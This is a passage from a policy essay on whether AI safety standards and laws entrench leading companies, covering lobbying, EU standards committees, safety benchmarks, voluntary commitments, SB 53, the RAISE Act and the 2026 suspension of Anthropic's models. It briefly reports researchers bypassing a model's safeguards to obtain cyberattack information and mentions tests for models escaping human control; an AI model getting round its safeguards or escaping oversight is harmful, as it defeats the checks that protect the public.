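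These answers count against the simplest version of entrenchment, where leading companies lobby for strict rules to keep others out. A former congressional staffer described a subtler version, in which a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because this costs it little and forces competitors to catch up.

The interviews give more support to the charge of legitimation. A think tank executive said that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House were in effect setting the agenda for regulation, which is close to what Campos had feared. The interviews would have supported Karnofsky if the experts had described lawmakers treating those policies as a minimum to build on. But Wei and colleagues did not identify a legislator who gave up a stricter rule because a company policy existed, and they noted that self-regulation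 can often be beneficial.

The table counts the interviews that named each channel and doesn't measure how much the channel changed any law. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through people they knew, and their list may have prompted answers that nobody would have volunteered. They also studied only corporate influence, so they left out the philanthropic network that Politico had investigated. That network included RAND, where Wei held a fellowship.

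Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023 and that industry hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These figures measure access rather than what industry asked for, but according to a congressional staffer, trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

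Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that in recent decades technology companies have very rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and have more often taken advantage of existing rules. He expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry. His account weakens the claim that incumbents are seeking protection, though companies can still benefit from rules they didn't request.

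Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, stricter disclosure and ethics rules, and procedural safeguards such as independent reviews of new regulations. They wanted civil society to have access before anyone drafts a law, since the first draft tends to determine the law's final form. Most interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and many thought little could be done about the social ties and admiration that make officials receptive to executives. Wei and colleagues also wanted researchers and auditors to have funding from outside industry. Open Philanthropy was already providing some, which Politico's sources also objected to.

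### Evidence in public comments

Some scholars worry about information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments to American federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

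Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources in their comments as businesses did, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with evidence. Businesses relied mainly on websites, and cited 83 percent fewer research articles than websites.

Businesses were not unusually likely to cite themselves either. Just 38 commenters, including universities, civil society groups and companies, produced 55 percent of all self-citations. However, 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities.

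This is good evidence against one route to regulatory capture. But a company's main advantage is what it knows about its own models, and it can use that knowledge without citing anything. Companies may also leave some of the citing to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues measured what commenters submitted to the agencies, so their results cannot show whom the agencies believed.

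### Seats on Europe's standards committee

The EU's AI Act leaves many technical details to private standards bodies. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, so the people who write the standard strongly influence what the law requires.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) examined who was writing the AI standards. The responsible committee, JTC 21, publishes no membership list, so the campaign group searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 55 percent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16 percent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 percent came from civil society. The European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the true proportions may differ.

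A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, an option small companies do not have. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. More than half of the 89 members of the British committee that helps form the national position came from industry, and two came from civil society.

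The membership numbers show that large companies had the opportunity for capture, but more than half of the corporate members represented European companies, not all of which want what Microsoft or Google wants. Equal numbers of members from multinationals, small companies and civil society would have been evidence against capture.

The large companies did not always win. According to an expert on the committee, big American companies pushed for an existing international standard on AI management, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Other members objected that the standard dealt with a company's internal processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, which was a problem for small companies waiting to learn how to comply.

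Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In its reply, which the Ombudsman published on 27 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) said that its officials are observers on the committee and that it can reject a finished standard. But it also confirmed that it had told the campaigners it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

On 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in a letter that important questions about transparency remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Her decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies dominate the committee.

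These standards cover high-risk uses of AI in places such as schools, workplaces and courts, not tests for catastrophic abilities. They are still a useful warning for Karnofsky's strategy because they show who takes part in writing technical standards when a law relies on them.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. The usual charge of safety-washing also covers policies and public statements.

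The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and standardised them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. A model's capability score was the sum of its standardised scores, weighted in this way.

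Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. If no models tie, this measure, Spearman's correlation, is

1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. It would be −100 percent if the safety ranking were the exact reverse of the capability ranking.

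In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
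| Human jailbreaks | It resists attempts to talk it out of its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and report the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one such test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included it only as a comparison for a different test of bias.

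About half the benchmarks correlate only weakly with general capabilities, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. Improvements on the highly correlated benchmarks can still be real. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, even if its developer achieved this only by making it more capable. But the developer would probably have made the same improvement without a safety programme, so it deserves little credit for having one.

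The study does not discredit dangerous-capability evaluations. They are supposed to find more danger as models become more capable, so the strongly negative result for biosecurity knowledge is expected. The finding should worry supporters of standards only if companies or regulators use benchmarks such as TruthfulQA as evidence that a dangerous model has become safe enough to release.

Ren and colleagues thought researchers also had a reason to exaggerate, because describing ordinary capability work as safety research could help them win grants. Several of the team, including its senior member, Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047. The criticism therefore came from people who wanted stricter safety rules.

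### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

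OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. The average was 53 percent. Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but that does not match the companies' individual scores.) Some may have had good security but not disclosed it, since publishing the details could help a thief. Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment depends on this kind of protection, and outsiders could do little to check it.

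High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because their models produced neither. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have advertised anyway. The scores show that the leading companies did some of what they had promised, but not how much of it they would have done without promising. Measuring that effect would have required Wang and colleagues to compare the companies' behaviour before and after the companies signed.

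The audit is also slightly relevant to entrenchment. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes the leading American laboratories, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. If a government had turned these commitments into law unchanged, the leaders would have needed to do less to comply. Money does not fully explain the gap, since Apple came last despite its wealth. Wang and colleagues thought some commitments were unsuitable for companies that mostly did not develop their own models.

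### What the companies' own policies require

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the content of 12 companies' safety policies, since a company can fully comply with a policy that requires little. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

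The companies scored particularly badly on stating how much risk they would accept, all below 25 percent. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Several judged their own risks relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

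Campos was one of the researchers, and the criteria came from a risk management framework he had helped write. Policies he had criticised in 2023 for lacking a numerical risk limit were bound to score badly on a test that required one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that AI risk management was young and that low scores might be natural.

A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, such as who may stop a project and who checks that decision, where the combined best practices scored 75 percent and the median company 20. Companies cannot blame that gap on immature science, because other industries worked out how to organise audits and oversight long ago. Critics could therefore point out that most companies had not matched what their own competitors had promised, without having to argue that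 the industry's best was not good enough.

### The 2026 safety index

The newest audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers conduct as well as policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

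On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed, with Mistral last at 0.33. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the highest grade was D+.

The index is not neutral. The Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The grades also depend on what companies choose to disclose. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. The institute acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and often could not distinguish poor safety from poor transparency.

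Its finding about pauses relies less on the experts' judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit, and some now made pausing depend on what their competitors did. Stelling and colleagues had already found some commitments weakening in 2025, often without a clear explanation.

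Critics who said that companies would rewrite their thresholds rather than stop were right about the direction of change. If the same companies had made firmer promises as their models became more capable, that would have been evidence against the critics. Karnofsky had hoped that embarrassment would deter companies from abandoning a standard, but by mid-2026 it had not been enough to make any of these four companies keep its original promise.

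It is less clear that the policies had made scaling respectable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding, which is not reassuring publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI had also recently endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. None of the three offered to go first, and all wanted other leading developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

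## 2025 to 2026: new AI laws, government testing and who gains

While companies were loosening their safety policies, lawmakers in Europe, California and New York were making such policies compulsory, as Karnofsky had expected. The laws also made it easier to test the criticism that standards entrench incumbents, because they specified which developers had to comply.

### Europe's code of practice

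The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission published a code of practice showing how developers could meet them. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to persuade the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A signatory writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It tests whether each model could escape human control, manipulate people on a large scale, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. It also reports to the Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, has independent evaluators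 test the model.

This is very close to a responsible scaling policy, except that a regulator reads it. Companies must now state their limits on risk, as Campos wanted, but they still choose the limits themselves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

The Act exempts most open models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The code lets signatories publish a model's weights if they judge the risk acceptable, and they must protect the weights from theft only until they publish them. Smaller companies get simpler ways to comply but no exemption based on revenue. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, a training run costing $10 million would cross the European threshold of 10²⁵.

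Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, saying it went beyond the Act. Mistral is Europe's closest thing to a challenger, and its chief executive had joined other European executives that July in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. This suggests that Mistral did not expect the rules to protect it.

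### California and New York

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to a rewrite modeled on California's law.

| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
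| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties begin | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Usually required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

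Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must follow its framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and protect employees who warn of danger. A developer that passes the training threshold but earns less than $500 million a year need only publish a shorter report on each model and give notice of serious incidents.

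SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and the state cannot stop it from releasing a model. Karnofsky had relied on embarrassment to hold companies to their standards. California added a fine for companies that break their own frameworks, but the maximum is no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

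Neither state exempts open-weight models. Developers have to explain how they manage the risk, but they don't have to recall the models or take responsibility for everything other people do with them. This removes most of Ball's objection to SB 1047, since a company can truthfully describe its precautions without guaranteeing that they will still work after fine-tuning.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, while OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Both companies welcomed the final RAISE Act while asking for a single federal law.

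The version of the New York bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In negotiations, Hochul got the ban removed and the fines cut by 90%. This is the best example so far of what Campos feared, a weaker standard becoming the most that lawmakers would ask for. It isn't conclusive, because Hochul was also under pressure from the industry and from a president hostile to state AI laws, and she might have vetoed the bill if she hadn't had California's law to copy.

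Other states went beyond California's level of regulation. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California went further too. Newsom signed a bill to create a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bar unregistered firms from selling audits covered by the bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He had still not approved a shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047.

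### Sacks accuses Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark.

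Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard and had supported SB 53 only because Congress was moving so slowly. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and compared such rules to food and medicine labels. He also thought modest rules now would help AI avoid regulation as restrictive as nuclear power's.

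A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Amodei quoted Vice President JD Vance's views on AI approvingly, which put Sacks in the awkward position of attacking a company that agreed with his own administration. Amodei also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

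The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm had invested in it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, broadened the argument by accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to make law for the whole country.

Sacks broadened it again in November, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had counted more than $1 billion in donations to work on existential risk and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source. Sacks noted that 83 percent of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

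Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. Matthew Adelstein is a student who writes about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about.

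Adelstein's point is a serious problem for Sacks's argument. Weiss-Blatt's total is believable, given how much donors spend on AI safety each year. But if the money had produced the distrust, Americans would probably talk mostly about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that alarming headlines raise people's concern, but only slightly. A gap of 44 percentage points between two countries with different governments, media and economies needs a much better explanation than donor spending.

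### Money against state rules

Most of the industry's political money went to Sacks's side. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political action committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The committee opposed state-by-state regulation and first targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions more into its own committees for state elections.

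Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, so Sacks could fairly count the donation as support for his theory about Anthropic. But Leading the Future alone began with at least five times as much. If state safety laws protected the leading companies, it is odd that people who led or had invested in those companies spent so much to stop the laws.

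The White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws altogether. In 2025 it had backed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

### Two accusations with one name

Sacks and the ethics researchers of 2023 both accused AI companies of using talk of catastrophe to capture regulators. Sacks thought capture would produce too much regulation and wanted to get rid of the state laws. But West thought it would produce licences that companies could obtain by ticking boxes, and she wanted stricter rules and real liability for harm.

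Raji's view was closer to his because she also expected licensing to strengthen monopolies. But she wanted lawmakers to pay more attention to discrimination, privacy and copyright, which would have meant more regulation in those areas.

One way to test these accusations is to compare what a company asks for with what it already does. If Sacks is right, Anthropic should be seeking duties that its smaller rivals cannot afford. SB 53 is a poor example, because a start-up doesn't have to write a framework until it has trained an enormous model and earned $500 million in a year. His complaint makes more sense if he meant the hundreds of other AI bills that states were considering, because even a small company may need a lawyer to work out which ones apply to it. But he would have to show that Anthropic was responsible for those bills, and its support for SB 53 doesn't show that.

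Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits better with the explanation that the former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues. Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so the law required little new work from it and obliged others to catch up. These were mainly companies such as Meta and xAI, which could afford to comply. When a careless company has to copy a more careful one, the public gains something, and so does the more careful company. It seems wrong to call this capture unless the law is weaker than it would otherwise have been.

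For lawmakers, repealing the rules is a sensible remedy if a company has captured them to burden start-ups, but if it captured them to escape stricter treatment, repeal gives it even more of what it wanted.

### A voluntary framework

The Trump administration's position shifted in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company first offered it only to selected partners. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up federal testing of advanced models.

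The order directed agencies to develop a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

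This was a dangerous-capability evaluation with a capability threshold, much as the standards-first strategy had recommended. Unlike the European and state laws, it didn't use training compute or revenue to decide who was covered, so a small developer with a cheap model could be covered if the model was good enough at hacking. Because the tests and the threshold were secret, a developer couldn't predict whether it would be covered.

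*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, described the order as a loss for Sacks's wing of the administration. It said Trump had earlier declined to sign a nearly identical draft with a 90-day review. The commentary still called the order a mistake, partly because most AI lab employees lack the security clearances needed to learn how the system worked.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. De Mooy (2026) pressed the administration for details in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to obtain those details. Karnofsky had imagined governments adopting standards that a public profession of testers had already worked out. Outsiders could not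 tell whether this framework borrowed from that profession.

### Anthropic's models disappear for 19 days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to customers worldwide. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of the safeguards and used Fable to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter.

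Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it refused. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Because the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, the company shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in making the problem sound small, but it also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models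 through a fair process set out in law.

OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it limited its new GPT-5.6 models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quoted OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government approved a general release on 8 July.

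Anthropic's models came back online on 1 July, after 19 days. The company had added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, and some users complained that ordinary coding and biology questions were affected too. It also promised to give federal testers early access to future models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards.

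Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare. He made the case at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounted to licensing, he argued, but the government was now deciding what standards a model had to meet, who got early access and when it could be released to the public. A company that had seen what happened to Anthropic would find it hard to decline a government request.

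People with quite different politics agreed with him. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order created an involuntary approval system, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* found that the government was shaping the industry case by case without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models. But it called this intervention the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release, without agreed thresholds or formal tests, against a company they were already fighting. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

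These events provide little evidence about how well if-then commitments work, since no published "if" triggered the government's action. But they show what can happen when officials become frightened before lawmakers have agreed on a standard. Someone who opposed SB 1047 because it gave the state too much power over models might reasonably prefer that bill to what the government did here.

Conner worried about a different kind of favouritism from the one Raji had described. A president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. That would protect the company the president favoured, which might not be the market leader. Ng's newsletter raised the more familiar danger that capture would let only a few models through, although Ng had his own conflict of interest as a director of Amazon, whose researchers had set off the dispute.

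### Anthropic writes a bill

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require developers to disclose safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would also create independent organisations to check developers' claims. In exchange, it would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

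In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could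 suspend a model.

Independent evaluators would inspect the companies and report imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. They would register with the department but wouldn't need a licence. The companies they inspected could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

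Safety advocates were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Bullock predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome inspections. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that a court would have to consider how blocking a model might hurt its developer and users, but not how leaving it available might hurt the public. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or define what made a model safe. With state laws gone, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

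Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on AI that carries out AI research. But he concluded that the bill put Anthropic's business first and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and disputes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company had taken the damage threshold from California law and was willing to reconsider it. It would also rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a laboratory was able to shut down its models. He defended the role of the courts because the government might abuse its substantial power to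 halt a model, but he accepted that the standard of proof could not be so high that nobody ever used that power.

Mowshowitz thought the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could not be undone. He also noted that the government would rely on evidence from an evaluator the lab had chosen. Both sides could point to Fable's withdrawal, which showed that officials could act within days, but also that they could act on weak evidence against a company they disliked. A law could let Commerce suspend a model for perhaps two weeks, then require the department to justify the suspension to a judge. That would answer most of Cimino's worry about abuse without leaving a dangerous model available while lawyers prepared their case.

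The draft is much better evidence for West's accusation than for Sacks's. Smaller developers could also easily afford its cheap, unlicensed audits, and it did not ask for expensive licences that only Anthropic could obtain. Anthropic would have gained protection from stricter state laws and from the government, which had given it good reason for fear the previous summer. Whatever its motive, a leading safety company had proposed a federal standard that would have displaced others and that many safety advocates considered weaker than the alternative.

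Anthropic also had enough influence to slow down a competing bill. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing legislation on advanced AI, but had put their agreement on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. The headline did not indicate whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill, but few start-ups could delay three senators' legislation in either case.

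That influence had limits. Amodei published a letter again asking the federal government to regulate every frontier developer, but his proposals got a cool reception outside his company, as Terry noted in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

### Whether the leaders gained

The government first targeted Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies that entrenchment should have helped. Anthropic lost its best models for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to release its new ones widely. These restrictions suggest that any attempt by the two companies to capture the government had failed.

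Anthropic showed little immediate sign of lasting harm. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and Bove still put its value at roughly $1 trillion on the day Fable returned. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thought the risk of officials switching off its models again could hinder the sale.

A smaller company might not have recovered so easily. If a start-up earned all its revenue from one model, evenly through the year, losing that model for 19 days would cost it about 5 percent of its annual sales. It might also lose customers who could not risk another interruption. Anthropic, by contrast, could still sell its older models, assign whole research teams to satisfying officials and negotiate directly with the commerce secretary. Raji's argument that only some companies could accommodate licensing therefore seems sound, although the government had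 not yet tried it on a small company.

The arrangements that followed may also favour large companies. When the government first relaxed the ban, it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, while everyone else had to wait. Four of the biggest technology companies will help write the scoring system for jailbreaks, which officials may later use to judge those companies' competitors. Nobody outside the government can check how much officials will rely on it.

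### Whether smaller developers carried the cost

The American state laws mostly work as Levine had said frontier rules would. They exempt ordinary start-ups and reserve the main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A challenger that trained a very large model before earning that much would have to do little more than publish a short report and notify the state of serious incidents. SB 1047 would have placed a heavier burden on such a company.

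Europe is the exception. Its threshold is ten times lower and doesn't depend on revenue, so Mistral has broadly the same safety duties as Google. The code's simpler procedures for small companies may help a little, but a company outgrows the EU's definition of small long before it can compete at the frontier. If safety rules are entrenching incumbents, the effect should appear first among European developers of Mistral's size.

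By December 2026, California's law had been in force for less than a year and New York's had not yet taken effect. The fairest test would compare developers just above and just below the thresholds, but there are probably too few developers near 10²⁶ operations for the comparison to be informative.

### Whether open models became scarcer

Opponents of SB 1047 had feared that developers would stop publishing strong models. Developers kept publishing open weights after Newsom signed SB 53, but that law was much less strict, so it did not fully test the prediction. In December 2025 Mistral published the weights of Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. Mistral had already signed the European code, the strictest of the three sets of rules, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

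The same month, the American chipmaker Nvidia released the first of its Nemotron 3 models with open weights. It also published training data and the recipes it used, which can help other developers build their own models.

These releases count against the prediction, with some qualifications. Both came shortly before SB 53 took effect, so they show only that the coming law did not deter these two companies. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, so its choice is weak evidence of what smaller developers can afford. Mistral is better evidence, though it might have published more, or sooner, without the European rules. The best open models now come from China, where developers are least exposed to American state laws. SB 53 can't have given China its lead, because DeepSeek released R1 almost a year before the law took effect, though the lead is what one would expect if regulation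 had driven open development abroad.

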